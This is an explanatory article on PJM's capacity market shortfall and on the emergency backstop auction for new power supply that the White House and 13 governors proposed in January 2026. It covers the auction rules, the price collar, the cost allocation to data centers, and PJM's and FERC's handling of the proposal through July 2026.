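# The emergency power auction for data centers in PJM, proposed by the White House and governors in January 2026

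## PJM's capacity market and why it fell short

The Reliability Backstop Procurement is a one-time auction in which PJM Interconnection, the largest grid operator in the United States, plans to buy new power supply. It is meant to help cover a shortfall in PJM's much older annual capacity auction, where PJM has twice in a row bought less than its own reliability standard requires. The Trump administration and the governors of all 13 states in PJM's territory asked for a backstop auction in January 2026. They wanted new power plants to get 15-year revenue commitments, paid for by data centers that had not secured their own new supply or agreed to disconnect during shortages. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which must accept PJM's market rules before they take effect, largely accepted the resulting proposal but suspended it in September 2026. PJM amended the proposal in October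 and now aims to open bidding on 1 March 2027.

PJM directs the flow of power over 88,417 miles of transmission line. It serves 67 million people in Washington, D.C., and all or parts of 13 states, from New Jersey to Illinois. It also runs the region's wholesale power markets and plans new transmission, according to PJM (2026). Utilities and independent companies own the power plants and sell their output through those markets.

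Power plants in PJM can sell both energy and capacity. Energy is the electricity itself, which they supply hour by hour. Capacity is a commitment to be available when the grid needs power, and PJM pays for it separately. A gas plant that runs only on the hottest afternoons sells little energy and may never earn enough from it to cover the cost of staying open. Economists call this the "missing money" problem, and capacity payments exist to solve it. PJM quotes the capacity price in dollars per megawatt per day and pays it for every day of a delivery year, the 12 months from 1 June. At $325 per MW-day, a plant with 100 MW of capacity to sell earns about $11.9 million a year on top of its energy revenue.

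### How the annual auction works

PJM has bought capacity through its current system since 2007. It normally holds the main auction, called the Base Residual Auction, three years before the single delivery year it covers, then holds smaller auctions to adjust for changes.

The capacity market starts from a forecast of peak demand. PJM's statistical models combine past weather, economic growth and trends in equipment use for each utility service area. Electric distributors, which own the local wires, and load-serving entities, which buy wholesale power for retail customers, then report large changes that the models have missed. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, explains that most of the data center demand in the forecast comes in at this second step. The timing and size of that demand are in considerable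 doubt.

PJM then calculates how much supply would limit shortages to about one event in ten years. It simulates 40,300 years of grid operation, using assumptions about plant failures and 31 years of weather data, and adjusts the reserve until the expected number of shortage days is 0.1 a year. For 2028/2029, that meant installed capacity 20% above forecast peak demand.

Power plants break down, run short of fuel or depend on the weather, so PJM credits every resource with less than its installed capacity. The size of the discount depends on the type of resource. PJM calls the discounted figure unforced capacity, or UCAP, but most people in the field call it accredited capacity. Lahvis and colleagues give the example of batteries that can discharge for eight hours. If adding 100 MW of these batteries reduces expected unserved demand by as much as adding 70 MW of hypothetical, perfectly reliable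 supply would, PJM credits them with 70 MW.

The ratings change from year to year. The same battery had a 62% rating for 2026/2027. The rating for demand response, which pays customers to cut their consumption on request, rose from 69% for 2026/2027 to 92% for 2027/2028, mainly because PJM began to require it to be available in all hours.

PJM also measures the amount it needs, its reliability requirement, in accredited megawatts. It multiplies the forecast peak by 1.20 to include the reserve, then by the average accreditation of the whole fleet, which is roughly 78% according to its figures. The requirement for 2028/2029 was 156,013 MW. That is only about 94% of the forecast peak because each accredited megawatt represents more than one megawatt of installed plant.

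PJM uses a sloping demand curve, so the amount of capacity it buys varies with the price. Under the current curve, before any temporary limits, PJM will pay its maximum price for quantities up to 99% of the requirement, half the maximum at 101.5%, and nothing at 106%. The maximum depends on the estimated cost of building a new gas-fired combustion turbine. An earlier PJM capacity market used a vertical line, which placed a high value on every megawatt up to the target and none on any megawatt above it. When FERC accepted the slope in 2006, it expected steadier prices, cheaper financing for new plants, and less reward for sellers who withheld plants.

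Sellers then submit the lowest price at which they would take on the commitment. Most existing plants must submit offers, but demand response does not have to. If a seller is large enough to move the price, PJM can limit its offers to roughly the cost of keeping the plant open, minus expected energy earnings. In the two latest auctions, those limits applied to existing generation across the whole region. PJM accepts offers from the cheapest upward until supply meets the demand curve. Every accepted seller receives the price at that point, whether its plant is 50 years old or still under construction. Transmission bottlenecks can push the price higher in some areas, though each of the two latest auctions produced a single price for the whole region.

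The single price has been contentious for decades. Its defenders argue that sellers who receive the market price regardless of their bid have reason to offer at their true cost, whereas sellers who receive only their own bid would guess at the clearing price and bid just below it. Critics point out that when new plants are expensive, a price high enough to attract a few of them also goes to the entire existing fleet, most of which can stay open for far less. Lahvis and colleagues cite estimates of up to $3,000 per kilowatt for a new gas plant, compared with $1,100 in 2022. PJM's independent market monitor put the cost of staying open in 2025 at about $149 per MW-day for an efficient gas plant and $79 for a solar farm, when the auction price was $269.92.

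PJM recovers the cost of capacity from load-serving entities in proportion to their customers' share of peak demand. A load-serving entity that owns plants, or has a bilateral contract with a developer, can use its capacity revenue to offset this charge. Some utilities stay out of the auction and secure enough capacity for all their customers themselves. For both reasons, the headline value of an auction overstates what customers pay because of it.

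Federal law splits authority over these bills between FERC and the states. FERC regulates wholesale power sales and interstate transmission, including PJM's auction rules and its charges to load-serving entities. States regulate retail rates, local wires and the building of power plants, so they largely decide how a utility divides a PJM charge among homes, shops and data centers.

### Results from 2024/2025 to 2028/2029

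For years the auction gave PJM more capacity than it needed, at low prices, but that ended abruptly. The figures below come mainly from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). Prices are for the whole region, and the value is price times quantity.

| Delivery year | Price per MW-day | Accredited MW bought | Value | Result against the reliability standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | 147,479 | $2.2 billion | Met: 20.4% reserve, 17.7% target |
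| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | 135,684 | $14.7 billion | Met: 18.5% reserve, 17.8% target |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 (cap) | 134,205 | $16.1 billion | Met, by 139 MW |
| 2027/2028 | $333.44 (cap) | 134,478 | $16.4 billion | Short by 6,623 MW |
| 2028/2029 | $325.00 (cap) | 138,318 | $16.4 billion | Short by 6,831 MW |

PJM changed its accreditation method for 2025/2026, which accounts for much of the drop in megawatts between the top two rows. PJM later restated the 2027/2028 shortfall as 6,516 MW. The shortfalls take into account the capacity of utilities outside the auction, which added 10,864 MW for 2028/2029 and brought the total to 149,182 MW.

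PJM attributed the rise of nearly 4,000 MW in the last row mainly to higher accreditation ratings and to fewer plants staying out of the auction. New plants and upgrades to existing ones contributed only 525 MW, down from 774 MW in the previous auction.

The shortfall means reserves of 14.7% instead of 20% and a greater chance of a shortage than one event in ten years, not that PJM expects to run out of power. *Facing economic, capacity, and regulatory pressures, PJM offers new policies* (Jaffe, 2026) reported that the grid stayed up on 2 July 2026, when demand reached a record 168,158 MW. But the region as a whole had never missed the requirement in an auction before December 2025, and it has now done so twice.

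### The price collar

The last three prices in the table are all at a price cap that began as a political settlement. On 30 December 2024 Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, filed a complaint with FERC against PJM's existing cap. He argued that customers could pay up to $20.4 billion extra over two delivery years and get nothing for it, because developers stuck in PJM's connection backlog could not respond to high prices. The governors of four other states backed him. Power generators objected that he had not shown the existing cap to be unreasonable.

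PJM settled by proposing a temporary price floor as well as a cap, and FERC approved this price collar in April 2025 for the 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 delivery years. According to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Dismissing Complaint* (2025), the cap for 2026/2027 would otherwise have been about $500 per MW-day and the floor zero. The collar lowered the cap to about $325 and raised the floor to about $175. PJM fixed both limits per megawatt of installed capacity and converts them each year using the accreditation of a combustion turbine, so the cap has varied between $325 and $333.44.

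In defending the price collar in 2025, PJM conceded a good deal to Shapiro. It said its market rules were working as designed, but acknowledged that holding the auction so close to the delivery year left investors too little time to build, so generators might be paid more than was needed to attract supply. Its consultants, the Brattle Group, estimated that shortages under the collar would still be rarer than the one-in-ten standard allows, but the second auction under the collar did not secure enough capacity to meet that standard.

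The price collar was due to expire after two auctions. In February 2026 PJM's board decided to seek a two-year extension. PJM's *Board Decision on Price Collar for 2028/2029 and 2029/2030 Capacity Auctions* (2026) cited support from the White House and the governors. FERC approved the extension in April. It saw this as a way to limit volatility while PJM considers deeper reforms, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

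Removing the price cap would have barely reduced the shortfall in the July 2026 auction. PJM reran the auction without the collar, using the same offers, and obtained only 77 MW more because it had already accepted nearly all the capacity offered. The price rose to $554.72 across most of the region and to $776.69 in the zone of ComEd, the utility for northern Illinois, which increased the total value by $13.3 billion. Even if PJM had accepted every offer, it would still have been more than 5,500 MW short.

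The cap therefore explains little of the auction's result, but it may have discouraged investment over time. A rerun with the same offers cannot account for any plants that developers never proposed because they expected a cap, and PJM warns that a cap below its normal curve can reduce investment.

### Competing explanations

Data centers are widely agreed to be the main source of new demand. The reliability requirement rose by about 9,900 MW over two auctions, from 146,105 MW for 2026/2027 to 156,013 MW for 2028/2029. PJM's figures imply that higher forecast demand accounts for some 6,200 MW of this, with changes in the reserve margin and in accreditation making up the rest. That demand growth alone is nearly as large as the gap. Between the 2026/2027 and 2027/2028 auctions, the peak forecast rose by about 5,250 MW, and PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 MW of that to data centers.

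Retirements removed spare capacity that might have absorbed this growth. PJM counts about 15 GW of generation closed since 2022. The latest auction included 2,941 MW less coal than the one before, mostly because plants had closed or switched to gas. Yet total installed supply grew in each of the last two auctions, by a total of about 5,600 MW. Retirements therefore better explain why PJM had little spare capacity when the data center boom began than why the shortfall then developed so quickly.

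State governments have tended to blame PJM's handling of new connections. PJM must study a project's effect on the grid before the project can connect, and for years it took applications one at a time, in order of arrival, until speculative projects backed up the queue. Lahvis and colleagues cite a finding that new gas projects waited an average of 7.4 years from applying until their connection agreements took effect. In July 2025 nine governors wrote to PJM's board that its "multi-year inability to efficiently connect new resources" had cost their states jobs and investment.

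PJM responds that its queue is no longer the main bottleneck. It now studies projects in groups and requires deposits that grow as a project advances. By December 2025, about 57 GW of projects had finished their studies and had signed or been offered connection agreements, but many were still stalled by local opposition, permits, equipment shortages or lack of finance. The two accounts are largely compatible, since a project that lost five years in the queue came out into a market where turbines were scarce and far more expensive.

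The explanation most relevant to the backstop auction is that PJM's capacity auction sets prices for only one year, while a new gas plant has to earn back its cost over decades. PJM's board acknowledged in early 2026 that a one-year commitment "may not match the current investment climate". PJM's *Powering Reliability Through Market Design* (2026) goes further and describes a "credibility trap". The market's designers had assumed that long-term contracts would shield most customers from price spikes, but those contracts were never consistently in place. High prices therefore hit customers at once, and politicians step in to lower them. Investors expect this, so they discount the high prices that should have attracted them. After the July result, Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy called this "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

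When PJM created its capacity market, New Jersey's regulators objected that fluctuating annual prices could not finance new plants. In 2011 the state ordered its utilities to sign 15-year contracts for 2,000 MW of new capacity at a fixed price. Utilities would pay a plant the difference if its auction revenue fell below that price and collect the excess if it rose above. Federal courts struck the program down as an intrusion on FERC's authority over wholesale prices, and in 2016 the Supreme Court rejected a similar program in Maryland. A state acting alone therefore cannot guarantee a plant a different price from the one PJM's auction produces while requiring it to sell in that auction.

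Pennsylvania's Office of Consumer Advocate, which represents ratepayers, rejects PJM's diagnosis. *Revisiting Root Causes and Their Implications*, a presentation for that office by Felder and El Atieh (2026), argues that the root cause is the decision to connect huge data centers faster than anyone can build supply for them. They consider prices and missing long-term contracts irrelevant: "the problem is that higher prices will not solve the problem". They would have data centers wait until the supply for them is ready, or connect on condition that PJM can cut them off before households. They also warned that long contracts signed now could lock in scarcity prices for years. Their remarks were preliminary, but the objection is serious for any plan built around 15-year commitments. Lahvis and colleagues take a position between the two, accepting that one-year prices are too weak to bring in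 new plants but cautioning that longer commitments shift risk onto existing customers.

The results of PJM's last two auctions cannot settle this argument, because hardly any new plant could have been built in time to respond to the prices, whether they held for one year or fifteen. After years of delays to its schedule, PJM held those auctions only about 18 and 23 months before the delivery year, although it designed the market on the assumption that a plant takes roughly three years to build. PJM is due to return to holding auctions three years ahead in May 2027, with the auction for 2030/2031.

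Under PJM's existing rules, if three annual auctions in a row fall more than one percentage point below the target reserve margin, PJM must prepare a special backstop auction and submit it to FERC. The White House and the governors made their request in January 2026, after only one such shortfall. The July 2026 auction produced the second.

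## What the White House and the governors asked PJM to do

The White House and the governors made their request in a document called the Statement of Principles. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and Energy Secretary Chris Wright signed it for the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body that coordinates the administration's energy policy. The governors of all 13 PJM states, eight Democrats and five Republicans, also signed. Muriel Bowser, the mayor of Washington, D.C., did not take part, according to Inside Climate News' *Clean Energy Advocates Criticize 'Glaring' Omission in White House Plan*.

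Sources differ by a day on the document's date. Latham & Watkins' *US Data Center Demand* (2026), a law firm's summary for clients, and the National Governors Association's *Governors Collaborate to Ensure Regional Energy Affordability* give 15 January 2026. PJM's *Problem/Opportunity Statement* (2026) gives 16 January, the Friday on which Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, Wes Moore of Maryland and Glenn Youngkin of Virginia signed in person at the White House. The Department of Energy's fact sheet, *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026), gives both dates. PJM did not help draft the document, and the White House did not invite it to the event.

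The Statement is not binding. PJM could decline to act on it, though FERC could order a change if it found the existing rules unreasonable. Kent Chandler, a former chairman of Kentucky's utility commission, said in Law360's *White House Backs State Govs In Push For PJM Changes* that governors "have little hard power in this area". But they had some leverage. Shapiro had threatened to take Pennsylvania out of PJM, and FERC's chairman, Laura Swett, appeared at the event, according to Hug (2026), in *White House And Governors Call For PJM Emergency Procurement Auction*. Within hours, PJM's board told its staff to start work on a backstop purchase.

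### The clauses

The signatories wanted PJM to begin a Reliability Backstop Auction by September 2026, even though its rules required three annual auctions to fail first. They also wanted PJM to skip its usual consultation with members. CSIS's *Exploring the New Math Puzzle of a PJM Intervention*, an analysis by Arushi Sharma Frank, quotes the line "no further CIFP processes are necessary". CIFP, or Critical Issue Fast Path, is PJM's accelerated version of that consultation.

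The National Governors Association describes the auction's purpose as filling the gap left by the latest annual auction, which covered 2027/2028. New power plants could hardly have been built in time to do that. In Bloomberg's *Trump Pushes for Emergency Power Auction to Support AI Boom* (2026), Teri Viswanath, an economist at the lender CoBank, said a data center takes 18 months to build and a power plant takes five years. On that estimate, a plant that won a contract in September 2026 would open in late 2031.

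New capacity selected in the auction would get 15 years of price certainty, compared with one year in the annual auction. Shapiro's office described this as "up to" 15 years. The signatories left the contract details to PJM, and Burgum called the plan "essentially guidance".

In the first of the cost clause's two stages, PJM would charge load-serving entities for new data centers that have neither secured new capacity themselves nor agreed to be "curtailable", meaning that the grid can cut their supply when power is scarce. For example, if a load-serving entity serves 500 MW of new data centers, of which 200 MW has a contract with a new power plant and another 100 MW has agreed to curtailment, it would be charged for the remaining 200 MW.

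PJM would then divide any remaining cost among load-serving entities according to their "remaining net short position". An entity is short if its customers need more capacity than it owns or has under contract. Entities with no data centers can be short, so households could pay for part of the auction through this second stage. CSIS omits this possibility in its summary, which assigns 100 percent of the cost to new data centers.

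Both stages end with a bill to a load-serving entity, and only the states can decide which retail customers pay it. The governors therefore promised to use "all available authorities" to ensure that their utility commissions design rates that pass the cost to new data centers that have neither their own capacity nor a curtailment agreement. Mills (2026), PJM's chief executive, quoted this promise in a May letter to the governors and warned that in states without such rates, other customers might pay. Chandler doubted that the governors could keep the promise, since they do not direct their utility commissions.

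The signatories also asked PJM to keep the price collar at its existing level for two more annual auctions. The Department of Energy described this as a limit on what existing plants can earn, but the collar applies to every seller in the annual auction, including new plants. Under the Statement, a developer could get a different price only through the backstop auction. Paul Segal, chief executive of the power producer LS Power, supported a backstop auction but wanted "no price-cap extensions", Utility Dive reported. Illinois's consumer advocate, the Citizens Utility Board, argued in *The devil is in the details* for keeping the cap and dropping the floor. A floor can only raise what customers pay. Investors seem to have thought the plan was bad for existing plants. On the morning of the announcement, shares in Constellation Energy fell 9.7% and shares in Vistra 7.4%.

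The signatories wanted PJM to count a large new customer in its demand forecasts only if the customer had made a serious commitment, such as signing a service agreement with a utility or depositing collateral. They worried that PJM would otherwise buy capacity for data centers that nobody builds. The National Governors Association cites an estimate by the consultancy Grid Strategies that US utilities together expected 90 GW of new demand by 2030, while other analysts expected about 65 GW. Frank pointed out that a collateral requirement favors companies like Microsoft and Google over smaller firms that build data centers to rent out.

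They also asked PJM to speed up its studies of new power plants, prioritize plants that win in the backstop auction, and finish each round of studies within 150 days. FERC had already set the 150-day goal in a national rule, Order No. 2023. Faster studies would remove only part of the delay, because many projects had stalled even after their studies were done, and Frank noted that a memo could not increase the supply of equipment such as transformers.

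Finally, the signatories asked PJM to reform the capacity market itself in time for the annual auction due in May 2027. They called this a return to "market fundamentals" and presented the other measures as temporary.

### Who would bid

Much of the press described a different auction. Bloomberg's first report, republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026), said "tech companies" would bid on 15-year contracts for new generation, and Axios' *Trump, governors push tech companies to pay for rising power costs* (2026) described the plan the same way. Utility Dive wrote that data center owners would bid on power purchase agreements. Maruf and Maher, reporting for CNN and crediting Bloomberg, said that only technology companies could take part. *Trump Administration and Mid-Atlantic Region Governors Announce Emergency Reliability Action*, on the law firm blog Gravel2Gavel, also said data center operators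 would bid.

In the Statement, developers of new capacity are the sellers. Latham & Watkins report that the 15-year price certainty is for "new capacity resources clearing in such Auction", and a resource can clear in a capacity auction only if its owner has offered to supply. The governors' promise, as Mills quotes it, is about passing on the cost "to procure new capacity through the Reliability Backstop Auctions". Data centers appear as customers who are billed. PJM designed the auction the same way. In its June proposal, *Reliability Backstop Procurement* (2026), sellers of new supply make the offers and load-serving entities pay.

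The difference matters because bidders choose how much to buy and at what price. If technology companies had to bid, their bids would show how much power they really expected to need. Kramer (2026), in *Shapiro backs plan with Trump admin to slow rising electricity prices*, counted this among the plan's advantages. Under the Statement, PJM would have to decide how much capacity to buy, and a data center would owe its share whether or not it wanted the contract.

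The capacity PJM buys in an auction serves the whole region, so paying the charge would not reserve a power plant for the data center. Bloomberg had suggested that technology companies could "lock in the electricity they need", but Frank wrote that the data center "might pay the mortgage" while the electricity flows into the shared grid. A company that wants a plant's output for itself has to sign a bilateral contract with the developer. If the plant is new, that contract would also exempt the company from the charge.

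### The $15 billion figure

The administration said the initiative would lead to "more than $15 billion" of new power plants. An anonymous White House official first gave the number to Bloomberg. Advanced Energy United, a clean energy trade group, traces it to a Department of Energy press release that is separate from the Statement. The number is best read as the administration's estimate of what the auction might support, since the signatories asked PJM to hold an auction but didn't specify how much to spend.

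The Department of the Interior's *National Energy Dominance Council Announces Landmark Agreement to Restore Grid Reliability* (2026) makes the bolder claim that "a coalition of leading technology companies has committed to funding" the plants, but it names no company. Only federal officials and governors signed the Statement, and its cost clause does not depend on any company having agreed to pay.

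The investment bank Jefferies estimated that $15 billion could add as much as 7.5 GW, Bloomberg reported, which implies a construction cost of $2,000 per kilowatt. That looks optimistic for gas plants, since recent estimates run as high as $3,000. In May PJM (2026) also said capital costs had risen sharply and construction times had more than doubled. The table below shows how the capacity that $15 billion could add varies with construction cost. It uses PJM's fleet-average accreditation of about 78% to convert installed plant into accredited capacity. The last column gives the cost of building enough plant to cover the 6,623 MW shortfall that prompted the request.

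| Construction cost per kW | Plant built for $15 billion | Accredited capacity | Cost of covering the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,100 (2022 cost) | 13.6 GW | 10.6 GW | $9 billion |
| $2,000 (implied by Jefferies) | 7.5 GW | 5.9 GW | $17 billion |
| $3,000 (high recent estimate) | 5.0 GW | 3.9 GW | $25 billion |

Realistically, $15 billion would have bought 5 to 7.5 GW of gas plant. The high end, at $2,000 per kilowatt, would nearly have closed the gap, and the low end, at $3,000, would have closed about 60% of it. These figures are rough because PJM rates each type of gas plant differently.

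The $15 billion figure is also a poor guide to what customers would pay. Gravel2Gavel compared it with PJM's capacity bill of about $16 billion, but that bill recurs every year and goes mostly to existing plants. The $15 billion is a one-time construction cost. Developers would recover it over many years, along with financing costs and a profit, partly by selling energy.

### "Whether they show up and use the power or not"

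The Department of Energy's fact sheet says data centers would have to pay for the new plants "whether they show up and use the power or not". This is meant to keep other customers from paying for a plant if the data center PJM bought it for never opens, or shuts down five years into a 15-year contract. Large buyers of gas and electricity often accept such terms, known as take-or-pay.

The cost clause does not guarantee that result on its own. It assigns costs to load-serving entities with new data centers, but if a planned data center is never built, the load-serving entity may have no customer to bill. If a data center goes bankrupt, someone must still pay the plant's owner the remaining years of guaranteed revenue. The forecasting clause would help by screening out speculative projects, but the collateral that gets a data center into the forecast may be far less than 15 years of capacity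 payments. To guarantee the result, PJM or the states would need long contracts with the data centers, minimum charges, or much larger deposits.

Some of the signatories recognized this gap. In April the governors of Delaware, Illinois, Indiana, Maryland, Pennsylvania and Virginia, joined by Bowser, asked PJM for protections so that consumers would not pay "if data centers default or PJM over procures capacity". Their letter, from the PJM Governors' Collaborative (2026), also supported the White House's voluntary Ratepayer Protection Pledge, in which participating data center companies had agreed to pay for new power supply whether they use it or not.

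The administration made inconsistent promises about how far it would protect residents from the plan's costs. The fact sheet said the plan would go ahead "without the hard-working people of the Mid-Atlantic paying a dime". The accompanying press release, the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026), said data centers would be made to "pay more for new generation than residential customers", a much weaker commitment and closer to what the cost clause could deliver.

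### What each side wanted

One of Shapiro's aides told Kramer that the auction was the White House's idea and that the price cap was Shapiro's condition for taking part. Within the previous week, the White House had proposed the meeting and the signing and offered to support the cap.

The administration wanted power for AI data centers and lower electricity bills before the November 2026 congressional elections, but those goals conflicted. Trump wrote that week that he never wanted Americans to pay higher bills "because of data centers". Three days later, Wright told an energy conference, "Data centers are not the problem. They're the answer." He and Burgum blamed high prices on the Biden administration and on the closure of coal and gas plants. But Inside Climate News noted that the three states with the steepest price increases in 2025 (Oklahoma, Wyoming and North Dakota) all rely on fossil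 fuels.

The governors were angry at PJM. Pennsylvania's Governor Shapiro said it had been "too damn slow" to connect new plants. He was running for reelection, and his office claimed in *Governor Shapiro Secures Federal Support to Extend PJM Price Cap* that a longer cap would save customers about $27 billion over two years. The claim has held up so far as a measure of auction costs. When PJM reran the July 2026 auction without the collar, costs rose by about half that sum. Maryland's Governor Moore emphasized supply, saying in his office's *Governor Moore Calls on PJM to Lower Energy Costs* that a modern economy could not run on "an energy market that blocks new supply".

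Two of the signatories, Youngkin and New Jersey's Philip Murphy, were about to leave office, so their successors inherited the promise to protect households. Murphy's successor, Mikie Sherrill, had campaigned on freezing electricity rates. She called the principles "a good first step" (Sherrill, 2026, *Statement by Governor-elect Mikie Sherrill on Governors' Principles for PJM*).

### The dispute over "baseload"

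The administration repeatedly said that the auction would pay for "reliable baseload" plants. Baseload plants run more or less around the clock. In its fact sheet, the Department of Energy gives coal, natural gas and nuclear as examples and contrasts them with wind and solar, which it accuses earlier policymakers of favoring.

The signatories probably did not agree to limit the 15-year commitments to baseload generation. Hug describes the commitments as for "new baseload generation", but Latham & Watkins, who go through the clauses in more detail, refer to "new capacity resources" of any kind. One of the Statement's headings, as reproduced in the Maryland, Pennsylvania and Delaware consumer advocates' *Reliability Backstop Mechanism* (2026), is "Provide revenue certainty to new generation", which also does not mention baseload.

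Environmental groups objected that the plan did not mention renewable energy. Julia Kortrey of Evergreen Action told Inside Climate News that clean sources were the fastest and cheapest way to meet demand from data centers. Claire Lang-Ree of the Natural Resources Defense Council feared that an emergency process would let gas plants "cut in front of" wind, solar and storage projects that had waited years to connect. The Sierra Club nonetheless backed the plan because it would make technology companies pay for their own power.

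Some governors shared the concern. On the day of the announcement, Murphy and Illinois's JB Pritzker, who had both just signed the Statement, wrote separately to PJM's board. They welcomed the price cap and the charge on data centers, but insisted that the plan not hold back clean energy, which they expected to lower bills, and that PJM protect it from federal interference. Moore called for an "all-of-the-above" strategy that includes solar, wind and nuclear. The group of governors who wrote to PJM in April, Pritzker and Moore among them, asked for a "technology-neutral" auction open to anything that could provide accredited capacity, including customers who cut their demand.

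Baseload is an odd standard for a capacity auction. PJM is short of capacity in the hours when the grid is under most strain. A gas turbine that runs only a few hundred hours a year can help fill that gap without being a baseload plant, and so can a battery. PJM's accreditation ratings already discount wind and solar, so banning them would exclude capacity that PJM counts as useful. PJM's June proposal had no baseload requirement and admitted new storage and demand response as well as power plants.

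## How the request became a proposal before federal regulators

The White House and the governors wanted the backstop auction to begin by September 2026. PJM spent more than six months working out the auction's rules and planned to open bidding on 30 September, but FERC suspended the rules the day before. PJM has since rewritten some of them.

### How PJM changes its rules

PJM is a private organization, but its market rules bind everyone who buys or sells in its markets once FERC accepts them. The most important rules are in PJM's tariff, which is on file with FERC and sets out PJM's charges, terms and procedures. PJM's board decides which changes to propose. For the capacity market, it has to consult PJM's members, who include power producers, utilities and large customers, but it can go ahead without their agreement.

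PJM proposes most changes under section 205 of the Federal Power Act. FERC considers whether the proposal is "just and reasonable" and whether it unduly favors some customers over others. PJM does not have to show that its plan is the best available. FERC normally has 60 days to act, and if it does nothing, the change takes effect automatically. It can accept the proposal, reject it, or accept it but suspend it for up to five months while it investigates.

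Under section 206 of the same law, FERC can impose its own rule, but only after finding that the existing one is unjust or unreasonable. Anyone affected can file a complaint asking for such a finding. Shapiro filed one in 2024, and PJM responded with the section 205 proposal that became the price collar.

The Statement of Principles had no formal place in either procedure, so PJM had to write a section 205 proposal to hold the auction. PJM could not yet use the backstop rule already in its tariff, and Mills (2026) acknowledged in *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* that the rule also had too little detail.

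### January to April: who should do the buying?

Mills's letter announced the board's decisions on 16 January, the day of the signing at the White House. The letter was the outcome of PJM's consultation with its members about how to serve data centers and other large loads, not simply a reply to the Statement. The idea of a backstop purchase was in circulation before the White House took it up. During the consultation, a coalition of Google, Amazon, Microsoft, the power producers Constellation and Talen, and the demand response company CPower had suggested elements of such a purchase. FERC had also asked PJM for more information about using its backstop rule, in a decision on data centers that share a site with a power plant.

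The board told PJM's staff to plan a purchase of enough capacity to meet the full reliability requirement, and asked them to consider charging load-serving entities that were short of capacity because demand in their areas had grown. It wanted the purchase to be temporary because it did not think PJM should keep signing long-term commitments on other companies' behalf for years. Utility Dive reported that the Statement would "inform" the work.

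In February, PJM presented its first ideas at a workshop for members. According to PJM's *Reliability Backstop Design Working Paper* (2026), it was considering two rounds of buying. The first would take projects that were nearly ready to build and could open by the 2030/2031 delivery year. The second would take plants opening by 2032/2033 or possibly later.

PJM "strongly" preferred that buyers decide how much capacity to purchase and how much to pay for it. It had not worked out who the buyers would be, but listed data centers, electric distributors, load-serving entities and transmission owners as candidates. PJM considered either requiring each zone with growing demand to sign its own contracts with developers, or buying the capacity itself and dividing up the cost, much as it does in the annual auction. It leaned toward buying the capacity itself because it doubted that buyers and sellers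 would agree on terms, and because it was unclear who would sign the contracts and whether they could be relied on to pay.

By 16 April, PJM had given private deals a much larger role. It proposed a first phase, from September 2026 to March 2027, in which PJM and its consultant, Charles River Associates, would introduce data centers and other buyers to developers of new supply, and the two sides would negotiate their own contracts. In March 2027, PJM would start buying whatever supply was still needed. Electric distributors would set the final amount, starting from an estimate by PJM.

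PJM made this change because power producers and large customers had told it that direct contracts would let them divide risks and costs more efficiently. PJM had no direct experience with such contracts and was advised that negotiating and signing them would take six months. The new schedule put PJM's own purchase about six months behind the date in the Statement.

### April to May: the auction moves forward

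FERC's commissioners criticized the March 2027 date the same day, according to Energy Central's *PJM Continues Grasping at Straws on Reliability Shortfalls*. Energy Central's *PJM accelerates backstop auction amid uncertainty over data center cost allocation* reports that FERC chair Swett said she was "perplexed" that PJM had set the date so far off.

FERC had another reason to care about the date, since it was about to extend the price collar, which could discourage new plants. In a separate statement on that decision, Commissioner David Rosner supported the extension but warned that without other changes it "will only make the situation in PJM more challenging". He was counting on the backstop auction to get new generation financed in the near term and on broader market reform after that.

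On 19 May, PJM's board moved the central purchase up to September 2026. Paula Conboy, the board's chair, wrote that waiting until 2027 posed "a heightened reliability risk" given how fast demand from large loads was growing (Acharya, 2026, *PJM moves up 'backstop' reliability auction to September*). She did not present the decision as a concession to FERC. But her reasoning included nothing new since April, when PJM had already forecast a shortfall of 50 to 60 GW within a decade, and the board chose the month the Statement had requested.

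As a result, private contracts no longer had a head start, and PJM would introduce buyers to sellers while it prepared its own purchase. On 9 June, PJM (2026) invited interested companies to respond by 21 July. Conboy argued that buyers could still sign contracts later to cover demand in future years. But a data center that wanted its own deal before PJM's purchase had a few months, instead of most of a year, to find a developer and agree on terms.

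The faster schedule also put pressure on the states. PJM's board urged them to write rules quickly so that households would not have to pay for the auction.

### June to July: the members' plan and the board's

PJM's members approved a backstop plan from a coalition of members on 30 June, according to *PJM stakeholders advance data center backstop procurement plan* (Howland, 2026). The plan won more than two-thirds support in a vote that PJM weights by sector, so that the sector with the most companies cannot outvote the others. Buyers would subscribe for capacity voluntarily, and PJM would not force anyone to pay for more.

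The vote did not bind the board. July's annual auction, the second to fall short, strengthened the case for compulsion. At FERC's meeting that month, Swett said the result added to the "alarm bells" about PJM (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’*).

On 27 July, the board rejected the members' plan. Conboy (2026) wrote in *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* that the plan had several constructive elements, but that a voluntary subscription could not give enough assurance that PJM would obtain capacity equal to the shortfall. PJM would instead set an initial target equal to the shortfall in the July auction and reduce that target for new supply that data centers had arranged themselves. Load-serving entities would have to pay for what PJM bought.

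This nearly reversed PJM's position in February, when it wanted buyers to choose the quantity. The board had good reason to change course, because new capacity makes the grid more reliable for everyone, so each buyer has an incentive to buy little and benefit from what others pay for. But a voluntary plan has a great advantage for a regulator because the people paying have agreed to it. Once the board made the purchase compulsory, PJM had to justify to FERC exactly how it would divide the bill.

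The auction was part of a larger package. The board also wanted a registry of large loads, using information that electric distributors would have to supply, and it wanted distributors to cut power to some new large loads before other customers when supplies ran short. The cuts would apply to loads that had not brought enough capacity of their own and that PJM could not otherwise serve at its normal reliability standard. PJM had called this idea "connect and manage" since January and now renamed it the Interim Resource Adequacy Service.

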